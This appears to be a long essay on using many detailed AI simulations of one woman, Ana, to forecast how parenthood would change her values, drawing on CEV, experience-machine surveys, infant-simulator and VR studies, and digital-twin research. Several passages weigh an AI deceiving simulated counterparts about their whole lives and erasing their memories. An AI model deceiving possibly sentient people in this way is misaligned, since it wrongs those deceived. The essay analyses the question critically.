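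*Acting only where the runs agree* is closer to CEV. If 970 counterparts wish they had talked to their partners about money before the birth, the AI can recommend that and say nothing about the job. CEV also considers how strong and clear preferences are. Yudkowsky suggests that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%. When the disagreement becomes too chaotic, a young AI of this kind leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, or shuts itself down safely, instead of guessing.

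Yudkowsky's rule of listening more readily to a "don't" than to a "do" applies to spread and muddle as well as to distance. Ana's AI could follow it by requiring 90% agreement before it recommends an option but only 20% before it warns against one. The 380 career-first counterparts would then be enough for the AI to warn Ana against taking the leave, while at least 900 counterparts would have to favor the leave before the AI recommended it. The designers would choose these percentages, and changing them could change the advice.

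Two days after writing such rules, Yudkowsky worried that building them into the starting version of CEV would make it too hard for humanity to replace the programmers' first design with a better one. He moved them to a list of features people might want in a world run by CEV, and would include them at the start only if they didn't hinder such changes. For Ana, the equivalent is to let her change the thresholds once she understands what they do.

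The AI can also *leave the choice open* and show Ana the results, including which differences come from chance and which from things she could still find out. CEV does the same for humanity where humanity's future depends on decisions it hasn't yet made. Waiting suits Ana's choice about her job, because a year's leave lets her see how she feels after the baby arrives. It works less well for deciding whether to have a baby, since she can't postpone that indefinitely.

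## Whether the counterpart may know that it is simulated

If a woman asks for 1,000 runs and each counterpart remembers the request, then 1,001 women remember making it, but only the original ever receives a report. When no report arrives, a counterpart will be almost certain that she is in a simulation.

Knowing that she is simulated could change how the counterpart lives and spoil the run. When her daughter Mia has a fever at three in the morning, she may go back to sleep because she thinks no real child is ill. At 41, she might have the values of someone who had spent ten years playing a game. The AI can prevent this by removing her memory that she is simulated, but she will then be wrong about her daughter, her marriage and why her world exists, and if she is a person, the AI will have deceived her about her whole life.

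The counterpart who goes back to sleep may also be making a mistake. If the AI models Mia in enough detail for Mia to be a person, a child really is ill and depends on the counterpart. A counterpart who understood this might get up as quickly as Ana would. But the designers can't tell the counterpart whether Mia is a person, because they don't know. Ana would never have to raise a child with that uncertainty about whether the child is a person.

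### What knowing could change

Knowing that she is simulated might weaken the counterpart's *emotional response*, such as her alarm when Mia runs towards a road. It might also weaken her *commitment*, meaning what she gives up for Mia and whether she keeps doing so when it is hard. And it might change her later *endorsement* of her new values. At 41, she could love Mia as much as any mother does and still decide that Ana should not be guided by that love, because somebody staged it.

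Emotional responses don't always affect people's choices. People cry at films without changing how they live, so a counterpart's tears over Mia wouldn't show that she would turn down a promotion for Mia.

A counterpart who knows that she is simulated may stay more committed than the comparison with a game suggests. A player can stop and go home, but the counterpart has no other life to return to. Her tiredness, her salary and her marriage are the only ones she will have, so she has reasons to take them seriously even if nobody else in the run is real. It is less clear whether she would take Mia's needs as seriously as her own.

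### Shocking a woman who isn't there

The best evidence on emotional response comes from a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. In the 1960s, Milgram told volunteers to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers in a memory test. The volunteers didn't know that the shocks were fake and the stranger was working with Milgram. In one condition, 65% of the 40 volunteers continued to the maximum of 450 volts. The deception and distress caused so much controversy that researchers can no longer run the experiment in its original form.

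*A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (Slater, Antley and colleagues, 2006) repeated Milgram's experiment without the deception. The 34 participants sat in a room whose walls and floor displayed a virtual world in 3D, and gave "shocks" to a computer-generated woman, the Learner. They all knew she wasn't real. For 23 participants, she stayed visible and audible, complained, and eventually demanded to stop. The other 11 saw her only briefly at the start, then received her answers as text, with no protests. In both conditions, she gave 20 wrong answers, each of which called for a shock.

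All 11 people in the text condition gave every shock, while six of the 23 who could see the Learner stopped early. Twelve of the 23 said they had wanted to stop, compared with one of the 11. Of the hundreds of people in the group's earlier virtual reality studies, no more than about five had withdrawn, all because of simulator sickness. The average heart rate of those who saw the Learner rose from 70 beats a minute at rest to 78 by the end of the test. In the text condition, it rose at first but had almost returned to its resting level by the end.

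The participants' behaviour is more interesting for Ana's purposes than their heart rates, because people watching a distressing film may be just as upset but don't expect to change what happens in it. Near the end, the Learner stared at the participant and said nothing. The rules counted silence as a wrong answer, but participants who could see her typically waited 23 seconds before saying "Incorrect", compared with seven seconds in the text condition. Eight of them read the question out again. Two later admitted that they had stressed the correct answers to help her.

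According to *Learning Empathy Through Virtual Reality*, Slater later distinguished two illusions that can occur in virtual reality. The *place illusion* is the strong feeling of being somewhere despite knowing that you aren't there. It depends on how the display responds as you move. The *plausibility illusion* is the feeling that the events are really happening, and it depends on whether the scenario is credible. *Encouraging bystander helping behaviour in a violent incident* reports that characters strengthen the plausibility illusion by looking at the participant. In one experiment, a virtual string quartet seemed more real when its members occasionally glanced at the listener.

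The counterpart would have little trouble feeling that she was in her kitchen, since she has no body anywhere else. But knowing about the simulation could weaken plausibility, her sense that the events around her are really happening. If an occasional glance from a virtual cellist helps sustain that sense, a daughter who reaches for her and calls her name should help a great deal.

The study is weaker evidence about commitment. Some participants could keep giving shocks only by continually reminding themselves that nothing was really happening, so their knowledge affected their behavior. Participants also reacted more mildly than those in Milgram's experiments, though this Learner protested less violently than his did. The text condition removed both the sight of her and her protests, so the results don't show which of them mattered.

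They are even weaker evidence about lasting values. The test lasted about ten minutes, and Slater and colleagues measured stress and hesitation, not what people cared about a month later. *An Embodied Perspective as a Victim of Sexual Harassment in Virtual Reality* found that some effects of virtual reality carry over to obedience in a later virtual scenario, but its participants did not live through anything like ten years of motherhood. Over ten years, the counterpart might stop reminding herself that Mia isn't real, or she might get better at ignoring the crying. Slater's experiment can't show which is more likely.

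### Experiences that depend on belief

Whether the counterpart knows she is simulated matters less for some experiences than for others. If she learns the violin, she has to train her fingers and ear even though the violin is simulated, and she can find out whether she enjoys practising. If her senses work as Ana's do, she can also discover that she likes Vegemite or finds a desert beautiful. For questions like these, the designers can probably tell her that she is simulated and still get a useful answer.

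Knowing about the simulation can change how a counterpart grieves. Suppose a woman asks how her father's death would change her. A counterpart who knows that she is simulated also knows that the father she remembers is alive outside the simulation. When the simulated father dies, she may feel much less than the original would. She may also have been grieving since the first day, because she will never see her real father again. Either way, she isn't going through the loss that the original asked about.

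Faith may be even harder to study this way. A believer who wants to know what he would value after losing his religion needs a counterpart who loses it for reasons that could also affect the believer. But a counterpart who knows he is in a simulation has learned that his world has designers, that they can hear his prayers, and that they aren't God. He might lose his faith because of that, or transfer some of it to the designers.

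Parental duty depends on believing that a child needs you. A counterpart who doubts that the child exists could still learn how she copes with broken nights and whether she enjoys reading to a four-year-old. But Ana most wants to know whether the child would come to matter more than her work, and a counterpart with that doubt can't fully answer this.

Whether the counterpart may know that it is simulated depends on why the person values an experience, not only on the kind of experience. Someone may love a forest for its colours or because its trees are 2,000 years old, and only the love of its colours would survive learning that a computer drew it. A rough test is to ask Ana whether she would still care about the thing if she found out that it was staged. If she would, the AI doesn't need to hide the simulation from her counterpart.

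### What people say about experience machines

A useful run about grief, faith or parenthood may require deceiving the counterpart. How much this wrongs the counterpart depends partly on whether contact with reality matters to people apart from how their lives feel. The best-known argument that it does comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in *The Experience Machine* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted, such as writing a great novel, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, believing it was all really happening. Nozick expected most people to refuse to use the machine, and concluded that something matters to us besides our experiences.

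Most people do refuse the machine, including 66 of 79 students in a survey that Weijers (2013) describes in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* But their reasons may have little to do with preferring reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, some of those who declined mentioned their responsibilities to other people, and about a third didn't accept part of the scenario, for example because they worried that the machine would break down.

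De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the question. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all their lives because of a mistake, and could now leave. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% chose to leave when the story didn't describe their real lives, 13% when their real life was in a maximum security prison, and 50% when it was that of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. De Brigard attributes both people's reluctance to enter the machine and many students' reluctance to leave it to status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for things as they are.

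These figures come from only 24 students per version, and De Brigard didn't ask any of them Nozick's original question. Leaving the machine would also mean losing everyone they had ever known, which is a good reason to stay rather than a bias. A later survey suggests that losing these relationships matters a lot. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) found that 42% of 140 people thought they should accept a permanent place in a machine. The figure was 68% in a second group of 101, who read that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own.

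People still seem to give reality some weight. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) asked 81 people to advise a stranger choosing between a real life and an equally happy machine life. Seventy-three recommended the real life. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that participants had no option to say the two lives were equally good. Rowland replies that participants explained their choices, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. That reply seems mostly right, although people who feel indifferent don't always say so when they have to choose.

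Together, the surveys suggest that most people care about living in reality, but many would trade it for happiness or for the people they love. So even a contented counterpart would have good reason to object to being deceived. The philosopher Shelly Kagan describes a businessman who dies happy, believing that his family and colleagues loved and respected him, when they were all deceiving him for their own gain. Most of us think he had a worse life than a man whose family did love him. The counterpart is like the businessman if her partner and Mia are scripts. If they are people who love her, she is mistaken about where she lives but right that they love her, which is probably what matters most to her.

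Her life also differs from the one Nozick describes, in which people choose their experiences in advance. Church Life Journal's *The Experience Machine Thought Experiment Expanded* quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who observes that people in interactive virtual worlds make real choices instead of following a script. The counterpart really decides whether to take the promotion, even though the company doesn't exist.

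### Agreeing first and then forgetting

As a compromise, the AI could ask the counterpart, when she first wakes, for permission to deceive her as well as to run the simulation. If she agreed, the AI would remove her memory of the conversation and of Ana's request, and begin the run. Nozick's 1989 version of his experience machine includes much the same step: "Upon entering, you will not remember having done this."

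Forgetting an agreement doesn't normally cancel it. If a patient consents to an operation and a sedative then erases her memory of consenting, the surgeon still had her permission. Some researchers also work with people who agree to know less than they otherwise would. In *Shock Treatment*, Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015) restaged Milgram's experiment with 14 professional actors, who developed characters with a director while the team withheld some of the context.

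But the patient wakes up within hours, and the actors could go home. Consent to research usually includes the right to leave. Six of Slater's participants used that right, but a counterpart who has forgotten the agreement can't. Her consent may cover the deception, but it is much harder to believe that it covers ten years in which she can't leave.

The AI could periodically let the counterpart choose again whether to continue. The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene imagines a company that interrupts its clients' programs every ten years, asks whether they want to continue, and erases their memory of the interruption if they do. Ana's AI could do this every six months, which would be an improvement because a counterpart could end a miserable run. But unlike Greene's clients, she has no life outside to return to. She can only continue, stop, or go into storage, and if she stops she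 also leaves Mia. She might therefore choose to continue without being content with the arrangement.

Removing the memory may also change who she is. The philosopher Ben Bramble worries that entering Nozick's machine might replace your consciousness with a different one. Christopher Belshaw worries that making exceptional experiences believable would require very invasive erasure. A man who has never written a page would have to forget a lot before he could believe that he was a rival to Proust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the thought experiment implicitly assumes that the person survives. That is fair in a thought experiment, but the designers of a real simulation can't assume that the person will survive.

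Belshaw's worry is less serious for Ana, because nothing about having a baby at 32 would seem incredible to her. The AI could leave almost all of her past alone, but Ana was so unsure about having a child that she asked for 1,000 simulations, and her counterpart needs to remember making up her mind some other way. If the AI gives her a memory of deciding happily over dinner, she may go into motherhood with more confidence than Ana has. The real Ana, if she has a child, will also have read the report, so a counterpart who has never seen one is living a slightly different life. Giving her a fake report would mean inventing the results before the simulation had produced them.

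### Answers with a purpose

The AI could let the counterpart live without knowing that she is simulated and tell her the truth at 41. This would protect her emotional responses and commitments during the run, and test whether she still endorsed her values after learning how she had acquired them. De Brigard's students imagined a similar moment, and their answers suggest that many counterparts would hold on to the life they knew. But imagined reactions tell us little about how someone would react if she really learned that her daughter was part of a simulation.

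Once she knows she is simulated, she also has reasons to choose her answer for its effects. She might exaggerate the joys of motherhood because she wants someone to go on valuing what she values. If she thinks the AI will keep running only the counterparts that are still useful, she might claim to be undecided so that it keeps asking her questions. She might refuse to say anything until it promises to keep Mia running. She could do any of this without being a bad person, since most parents would distort the truth to save their child.

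Running many counterparts doesn't solve the problem. One dishonest answer in 1,000 would hardly affect the result, and a counterpart might conclude that lying was pointless. But the others started out as the same woman and face the same choice, so they may well reason as she does. Suppose that a share p of the counterparts really put family first, and that a share h of the rest say they do because they think this will help them survive. The share who report putting family first is

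r = p + (1 − p) · h

If 62% really put family first and h is 40%, about 77% will tell the AI that they do. The AI could calculate the true share if it knew h. If it knows only that h is between zero and 40%, the true share could be anything from 62% to 77%.

Watching what the counterparts do instead of asking them would help, since ten years of choices are harder to fake than one answer. It would help less if they had known all along that they were simulated, because a counterpart who expects the AI to judge her by her choices can choose with that in mind. The designers could also decide before the runs begin to store or continue every counterpart regardless of what she says. If she believed them, she would have much less reason to lie in order to survive, but she might still lie to win Ana over.

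A better approach is to ask twice. Before telling the counterpart anything, the AI could have a friend ask her over dinner what she would say to herself at 31. It could then reveal the simulation, give her time to take it in, and ask again. Suppose 620 of the 1,000 put family first at dinner and 540 do so afterwards. The drop of 80 might reflect shock, strategy or a real change of mind about values that rested on a false belief. To estimate the effect of strategy, the AI could tell a random half of the counterparts that Ana will see their second answer and the other half that she won't, and keep its word to both. With 500 in each half, it could detect a difference of more than about six percentage points. But the counterparts may not believe what it tells them, because it will have just admitted to deceiving them for ten years.

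## What immersive simulation does to people's values

Slater's virtual Milgram experiment lasted about ten minutes. Other researchers have put people through longer or more personal simulations, such as a weekend with a robotic baby or an eviction in virtual reality (VR), and some followed up weeks or years later. These studies are relevant to Ana's question because the participants went through an incomplete version of an experience and knew it was artificial. If incomplete versions reliably moved people's values in the same direction as the real experience, Ana's AI could leave out a lot of detail and still learn something about her.

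But the studies test only one part of the proposal, because they put real people through a crude experience, while Ana's counterpart would be a model living through a far richer one. If a doll fails to teach a teenager about motherhood, ten detailed years might still teach the counterpart, and even if the doll succeeded, that wouldn't show that the counterpart changes as Ana would.

### A weekend with a robotic baby

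*Efficacy of infant simulator programmes to prevent teenage pregnancy* (Brinkman, Johnson and colleagues, 2016) reports the closest thing to a test of simulated parenthood, a trial in Perth, Western Australia. Schools lend students dolls that cry like babies, hoping that a few nights of caring for one will put them off early parenthood. According to The Lancet's *Baby simulator programme may make teenage girls more, not less, likely* (2016), similar programmes run in 89 countries.

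The researchers enrolled 57 of the 66 eligible schools and used a table of random numbers to assign 28 to the programme and 29 to a control group. Between 2003 and 2006, 1,267 girls aged 13 to 15 went through the programme and 1,567 received the usual health lessons. The trial's protocol, Brinkman, Johnson and colleagues' *Study protocol for the evaluation of an Infant Simulator based program* (2010), explains why the team randomised whole schools. In earlier pilots, girls had reportedly held sleepovers while looking after the dolls, so girls in a control group at the same school might have taken part.

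Each girl had the doll for 64 hours, from Friday afternoon to Monday morning. It weighed about three kilograms and followed the sleeping and feeding pattern of a six-week-old. When it cried, she had to work out whether to feed, change, burp or rock it, and it responded only to the identity bracelet on her wrist. It recorded any neglect or rough handling, and a school nurse went through the record with her on Monday. The programme included four lessons, a workbook and a video in which teenage mothers described the joys and difficulties of their lives.

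The researchers used hospital and abortion clinic records to follow the girls until age 20. *Use of infant simulators does not reduce teenage pregnancies* (Barclay, 2016) gives the totals in the last row.

| By age 20 | Programme (1,267 girls) | Control (1,567 girls) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one birth | 97 (8%) | 67 (4%) |
| An abortion as the first pregnancy event | 113 (9%) | 101 (6%) |
| Any pregnancy | 210 (17%) | 168 (11%) |

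After adjusting for differences between the groups, Brinkman and colleagues estimated that girls in the programme had 1.36 times the pregnancy risk of girls in the control group (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 1.67). The programme was meant to lower that risk. Brinkman told Scientific American, in *Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program Actually Promotes It*, that her team had expected an improvement or no difference.

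The way the girls joined the trial could explain much of this result. Bolzern, Mitchell and Torgerson (2019), in *Baseline testing in cluster randomised controlled trials*, point out that recruitment began after the schools were randomised, so each girl knew before agreeing to take part whether she would get a doll. In the programme schools 58% of girls agreed, compared with 45% in the control schools. The protocol describes the doll as an incentive, and girls who wanted one for the weekend may already have been keener on babies.

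The groups differed from the start. The control girls came from better-off families, and fewer had ever been responsible for a baby (52% against 59%), but slightly more had already had sex (18% against 15%). Bolzern and colleagues calculate that six of the ten differences they checked were statistically significant, far more than chance would normally produce. The programme girls' risk was about 1.55 times that of the control girls before adjustment and 1.36 times after it, but adjustment can correct only for measured differences.

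In the protocol, the researchers used health department figures for girls of the same ages and postcodes to predict that 16.8% of the control group would have a known pregnancy. Only 10.7% did, while the programme group's rate was 16.6%, almost exactly what was expected without any programme. The prediction may have been too high, since volunteers aren't typical and pregnancy rates change over time. Still, a control group at unusually low risk would explain these numbers at least as well as a doll that causes pregnancies. The trial is good evidence that the programme didn't prevent pregnancy, but much weaker evidence that it made pregnancy more likely.

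### What the doll left out

If the doll did raise the risk, there are several possible reasons. Barclay mentions speculation in other studies that some girls thought a real baby would be easier, and that others enjoyed the attention. Girls may also have grown attached to the doll. CounterPunch's *Thinking Over Baby Think It Over* (2017) quotes Brinkman as saying that some girls locked it in a garden shed or muffled its microphone, but that most became very attached to it and some didn't want to give it back. In an experiment, *Robot Helps When Robot Fits* found that even the appearance of a baby robot could temporarily make people's attitudes towards having children more favourable.

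Although the result was the opposite of what the programme's designers wanted, the doll may still have affected girls the way a real baby would. Looking after a real baby might make a girl more eager to have one, and the doll may have done the same. The trial can't settle this because it had no group of girls who spent the weekend with a real baby.

Pregnancies are also a poor measure of values. A girl can become pregnant without wanting a child, and more than half of the 210 pregnancies in the programme group ended in abortion. Questionnaires can also mislead. In a 1997 pilot of the programme with 300 teenagers, participants leaned towards delaying pregnancy when researchers asked them a week later and again at three months. Anyone relying on those answers would have wrongly expected the later trial to find fewer pregnancies.

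The trial also tested a package that included the doll, lessons and a video, so nobody knows how much the doll itself contributed. The parenting site Growing Your Baby printed a related complaint from the manufacturer that the researchers had evaluated their own adaptation and not the company's product.

The main lesson for Ana's case is that leaving out parts of an experience can reverse or exaggerate its effect, as well as weaken it. The doll supplied broken nights but no pregnancy, first smile or second month. Suppose that, on some scale, attachment to a real child would raise the importance Ana gives to family by five points and exhaustion would lower it by three, for a net rise of two. A simulation that reproduced all of the exhaustion but only a fifth of the attachment would lower it by two, while one that reproduced all of the attachment and none of the exhaustion would raise it by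 five. So an AI can't assume that a rough simulation will get even the direction of the change right. It would have to know which parts of motherhood the simulation left out and roughly how much each matters.

### Fifteen minutes of homelessness

Promoters of virtual reality have called it an "ultimate empathy machine". *Building long-term empathy* (Herrera, Bailenson and colleagues, 2018) tested that claim with a simulation of becoming homeless. Participants lost their jobs, sold their belongings to pay the rent and were still evicted. They then slept in a car until the police impounded it, and spent the night on a bus where one stranger might try to steal their backpack and another might sit uncomfortably close.

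In the first study, about half of the 117 participants went through the story in a VR headset. The others read it and imagined it happening to them. Both versions took about 15 minutes, and everyone answered further surveys two, four and eight weeks later.

The VR group reported more empathy immediately afterwards, but the difference had disappeared by the two-week survey. Attitudes towards homeless people were similar in the two groups at first, then worsened in both, though more slowly in the VR group. On a nine-point scale, the VR group was 0.56 points more favourable after two weeks and half that, 0.28 points, after eight. The simulation may therefore have had a lasting but shrinking effect on attitudes.

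Participants could also sign a petition for more affordable housing, after a reminder that the measure would raise their taxes. The two groups had just expressed almost identical support for the measure, averaging 4.07 and 4.09 out of 5. Yet 49 of 60 people in the VR group signed (82%), compared with 35 of 57 readers (61%). An AI that only asked these people for their views would have missed the difference in their choices.

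The second study, with 439 people, makes the headset's contribution less clear. It added a group that went through the story on an ordinary screen and a group that read only facts and statistics about homelessness.

| What participants did | Signed the petition |
|---|---|
| Went through the story in VR | 98 of 115 (85%) |
| Read facts and statistics | 80 of 107 (75%) |
| Went through the story on a screen | 75 of 113 (66%) |
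| Read the story and imagined it | 66 of 104 (63%) |

The people who read the facts felt the least empathy, but more of them signed than in either group that followed the story without a headset. The difference between the fact readers and the VR group wasn't statistically significant. Herrera and colleagues conclude that empathy probably didn't cause the signatures. They didn't measure attitudes beforehand or include a group that did nothing, so VR may have made people more willing to sign, or imagining the story may have made them less willing.

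The choice of scenes may have mattered too. On a scale that measures dehumanisation, people in the VR group rated homeless people as slightly less "evolved" than did people who went through the same scenes on a screen. The difference was only marginally significant. The researchers suspect that the man on the bus caused it, because he seemed to invade the personal space only of people wearing headsets. Ana's AI faces the same risk when it chooses the characters in a simulation. One frightening neighbour could change what a counterpart thinks of a whole town, and a more vivid simulation could make the distortion worse.

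Reviews of the wider research also find strong feelings but uncertain lasting effects. *Therapeutic modulation of empathy* (2026) reports that VR moderately increases emotional empathy (sharing what another person feels) in the short term, by about half a standard deviation (0.51, 95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.88). Emotional empathy then returns to its earlier level over time. The estimate for cognitive empathy (understanding another person's point of view) is 0.21, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.79, so VR could plausibly raise or lower it.

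These figures concern empathy, not values. *The effectiveness of digital interventions for enhancing empathy in adults* (Williams, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of randomised trials, describes empathy as imagining another person's perspective and then having a vicarious emotional experience. Someone can do both without changing what they want.

What people learn in VR may also be narrow. In *Virtual reality perspective-taking increases cognitive empathy for specific others* (Van Loon, Bailenson and colleagues, 2018), 180 participants played economic games with a partner who was supposedly a fellow student. Some first lived through a simulated day as that partner, some as a different person, and the rest did something neutral in VR. Only those who had lived the partner's day became more inclined to consider the partner's perspective. This is some evidence that what a counterpart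 learns from Mia may not carry over to another child.

### Blindfolds and borrowed wheelchairs

Disability simulations show how a vivid experience can worsen people's understanding. Silverman, Gwinn and Van Boven (2015) blindfolded students to simulate blindness. According to the National Federation of the Blind's *Disability Simulations* (2017), about half of the blindfolded students thought that blind people have trouble living independently at home, compared with about a third of those who hadn't worn blindfolds. The blindfolded students also predicted that they would take longer to adjust to blindness themselves and that it would limit them more.

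That last prediction is much like the one Ana wants. The students were estimating what their own lives would be like after a major change, but the simulation gave them first-hand information about only the first few minutes. Unlike most people who have been blind for ten years, a blindfolded student hasn't learned to use a cane or find her way around the kitchen by touch.

A toy formula shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a woman who goes blind would rate her ability to manage at 3 out of 10 on the first day and eventually at 8, and that she closes half of the remaining gap every six months. After t months, her rating is

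R(t) = 8 − 5 × (1/2)^(t/6)

After a blindfold session, R is still almost exactly 3. After a year it is 6.75, and after five years it is very close to 8. A thousand sessions would produce the same result as one, because they all sample the same moment. A more realistic blindfold wouldn't help either, since R is also 3 on the first day of real blindness. The simulation has to last long enough for R to change, and the person in it has to be able to learn.

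This supports long runs like Ana's. Ten years would include the broken nights and the years after them, and a counterpart would probably have become a competent mother long before the read-out. But a counterpart that couldn't form new habits would still cope as she did in the first week, however long the AI ran her.

In *Crip for a day*, Nario-Redmond, Gospodinov and Cobb (2017) measured people's moods and attitudes before and after they simulated disabilities. The first experiment randomly assigned 60 undergraduates, some of whom had disabilities, to simulations of dyslexia, hearing loss or limited mobility. The second involved 50 students in a laboratory. The simulations caused distress and didn't improve attitudes towards disabled people, even though participants reported more concern and a better "understanding of what the disability experience is like". Medical Xpress reported in *New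 research shows role-playing disability promotes distress, discomfort and disinterest* (2017) that participants often came away feeling fear, apprehension and pity.

If Ana spent a weekend with a doll or an hour in a headset, she might feel that she finally knew what motherhood was like, but that feeling would be poor evidence that she did. A counterpart's confidence is more credible after ten years, but the AI would still need another way to check it.

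Disability simulations have other flaws besides leaving out adaptation. In *Our Stance on Empathic Modeling/Disability Simulations/Immersive Experiences*, the University of Illinois's disability service objects that students can "take off" the disability when they return the wheelchair. It also notes that 75% to 80% of the university's disabled students have disabilities that others can't see, so a wheelchair represents only a small part of disability.

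Some simulations of impairment have had better results. Herrera and colleagues mention software that scrambles a person's writing to imitate aphasia, a language disorder. Its users said they were more understanding of people with speech impediments. But Herrera and colleagues also mention a study in which 15 minutes of intrusive noises, meant to imitate schizophrenia, worsened people's attitudes towards those who have it. Overall, *Whose Knowledge Matters* finds little evidence that disability simulations improve attitudes and some evidence that they encourage negative judgements.

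### Duration, stakes and what researchers measured

| Study | Length | What participants had at stake | Follow-up | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brinkman and colleagues, infant simulator | 64 hours, plus lessons | Sleep, a free weekend and a nurse's questions on Monday | Until age 20 | Births and abortions |
| Herrera and colleagues, first study | 15 minutes | Nothing in the story; higher taxes if the petition succeeded | Eight weeks for attitudes, none for signing | Feelings, attitudes, a donation and a signature |
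| Herrera and colleagues, second study | 15 minutes | The same | None | Feelings, support for the measure, a donation and a signature |
| Van Loon and colleagues | One VR session | Money in the games, as participants believed | None | Perspective-taking and play in the games |
| Silverman, Gwinn and Van Boven, blindness | One session | Very little | None | Judgements about blind people and predictions about oneself |
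| Nario-Redmond and colleagues | One session | Very little | None | Mood, attitudes and intentions |

The longest of these simulations lasted 64 hours, which is less than 0.1% of ten years. It is also the only one that researchers followed up for years, and they measured its effect on pregnancies. The shorter studies come closer to measuring values, but most took their last measurements on the day of the simulation. Herrera and colleagues cite two VR studies that checked again after a week. People who had cut down a virtual tree still reported stronger intentions to protect the environment, while people who had embodied a cow or a coral in VR had lost the closeness to nature they felt at first. These results are too mixed to predict what would remain after a year.

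The low stakes may matter as much as the short duration. A mother who stays home with a sick child may lose a promotion, and having given it up may be part of what makes the child so important to her. No participant in the human studies gave up anything comparable. Ana's counterpart would lose her promotion inside the run, and the loss would affect her salary and her marriage for years afterwards. Because the human studies lacked such lasting losses, their weak effects on attitudes are little evidence of how strongly a detailed run would affect her.

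None of the studies measured how someone ranks the main things in her life against one another, which is what Ana most wants to know. A person's attitude towards homeless people can improve without changing how much she cares about her career. The Australian questionnaires came closest. Girls answered questions about life goals, such as how important it was to finish school or go to university, before the programme and again four weeks and six months after it.

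### The same people, before and after the real thing

To find out whether a simulation moves values in the right direction, researchers would have to measure people's values after the simulation and again after the same people have the real experience. No published study appears to do this. Comparing blindfolded students with people who are blind wouldn't be enough, since the two groups may have differed all along.

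One small study did observe the same people with both a simulator and a real baby. *Preliminary Evaluation of the Step‐by‐Step Parenting Program* describes two expectant parents with intellectual disabilities who practised tasks such as bathing and changing a baby on an infant simulator. They mostly kept up their skills afterwards and used them with their own baby. The trainers left the doll's crying programme switched off at the parents' request, and the practice still worked. This shows only that a doll can teach childcare skills, because the researchers didn't ask whether practising had given the parents any idea of how much the baby would matter to them.

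In the Australian trial, Brinkman and colleagues planned to visit participants at home six months after the birth of a first child and ask about depression, breastfeeding, support from others and what the mother remembered of the programme. If they had also repeated the questions about life goals, they could have compared what the same girls cared about before the doll, after the doll and after the baby. As many as 97 girls from the programme became mothers before they were 20. Comparing them with the girls who hadn't had children could have helped separate the effects of motherhood from those of growing up.

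## Language models that imitate particular people

In the infant simulator and virtual reality studies, real people went through crude imitations of an experience. A language model can instead imitate a real person, and researchers can ask it about any experience they can describe. Such a model is the only kind of counterpart anyone could build for Ana today. Researchers have tested these models on thousands of people, so there is good evidence of what they get right and wrong.

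### How to build a digital twin

Suppose Ana spends two hours telling an AI interviewer about her childhood, work and relationships, then fills in a long questionnaire. A researcher puts the transcript and her answers into a language model's prompt, adds a question she hasn't answered, and instructs the model to reply as Ana would. The model is now acting as her digital twin, but its weights haven't changed, and it could imitate someone else as soon as the researcher swapped in another person's transcript and answers.

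The researcher could also fine-tune the model, which means training it further so that its weights change. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, gives the example of DigiDan, a version of GPT-3 that researchers trained on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Readers, some of them Dennett scholars, couldn't reliably tell its answers from his. Few people have written as much as Dennett, so Lang suggests using interviews, questionnaires and records of online activity for everyone else. He favours combining them, because people may lack insight into themselves and data about their behaviour is often hard to interpret.

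A twin differs from a persona built from demographic traits. A persona prompt might describe a 31-year-old woman with a degree, a partner and a full-time job, and the model would answer the same way for every woman who fits. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) defines a twin's task as answering new questions as one particular individual would. Ana's twin works from her own answers, so it could in principle pick up that she is more attached to her job than most such women. To find out whether it does, researchers have to compare its answers with the persona's as well as with Ana's.

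### Normalised accuracy

The usual test is to withhold some of a person's answers and see whether the twin can reproduce them. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) provides a public dataset for this purpose. A group of 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions over three sessions in early 2025. The questions covered personality, reasoning ability, attitudes to money and well-known experiments on biased judgement. In a fourth session about two weeks later, the participants answered 88 of the questions again.

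The repeated questions matter because people don't always agree with themselves. If Ana gives a different answer a fortnight later, it seems unfair to expect her twin to have known the first one. Researchers therefore often report

normalised accuracy = twin's agreement with the person ÷ person's agreement with their own earlier answers

Suppose Ana answers 100 questions and gives the same answer to 80 of them two weeks later. A language model that imitates her matches 70 of her original answers, so its normalised accuracy is 70 ÷ 80, or 87.5%.

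The twins in Toubia and colleagues' study did about this well. They scored 71.7% against the participants' own 81.7%, which gives a normalised accuracy of about 88%. But random guessing scored 59.2%, partly because near misses earned partial credit, so a twin that knew nothing about anyone would have had a normalised accuracy of 72%. A fairer measure is how far the twin gets from an uninformed guess to the person's own consistency:

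share of the gap closed = (twin − guess) ÷ (person − guess)

If guessing matches 59 of Ana's answers, her twin closes 11/21 of the gap, or about 52%. For the real twins, the figure is 56%.

A normalised accuracy of 100% wouldn't mean that a twin was perfect either. If Ana is unsure about a question and answers yes 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, her answers on two occasions will match 68% of the time. A twin that always answers yes will match her 80% of the time. Its normalised accuracy would be 118%, even though its answers don't reflect her uncertainty.

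### What two hours of interview add

The best-known twins come from a study first released in 2024 by Joon Sung Park, who led the work on the virtual town. It reported that twins built from interviews reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. The current version, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), repeats the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026. This version is the strongest evidence so far that twins can imitate particular people.

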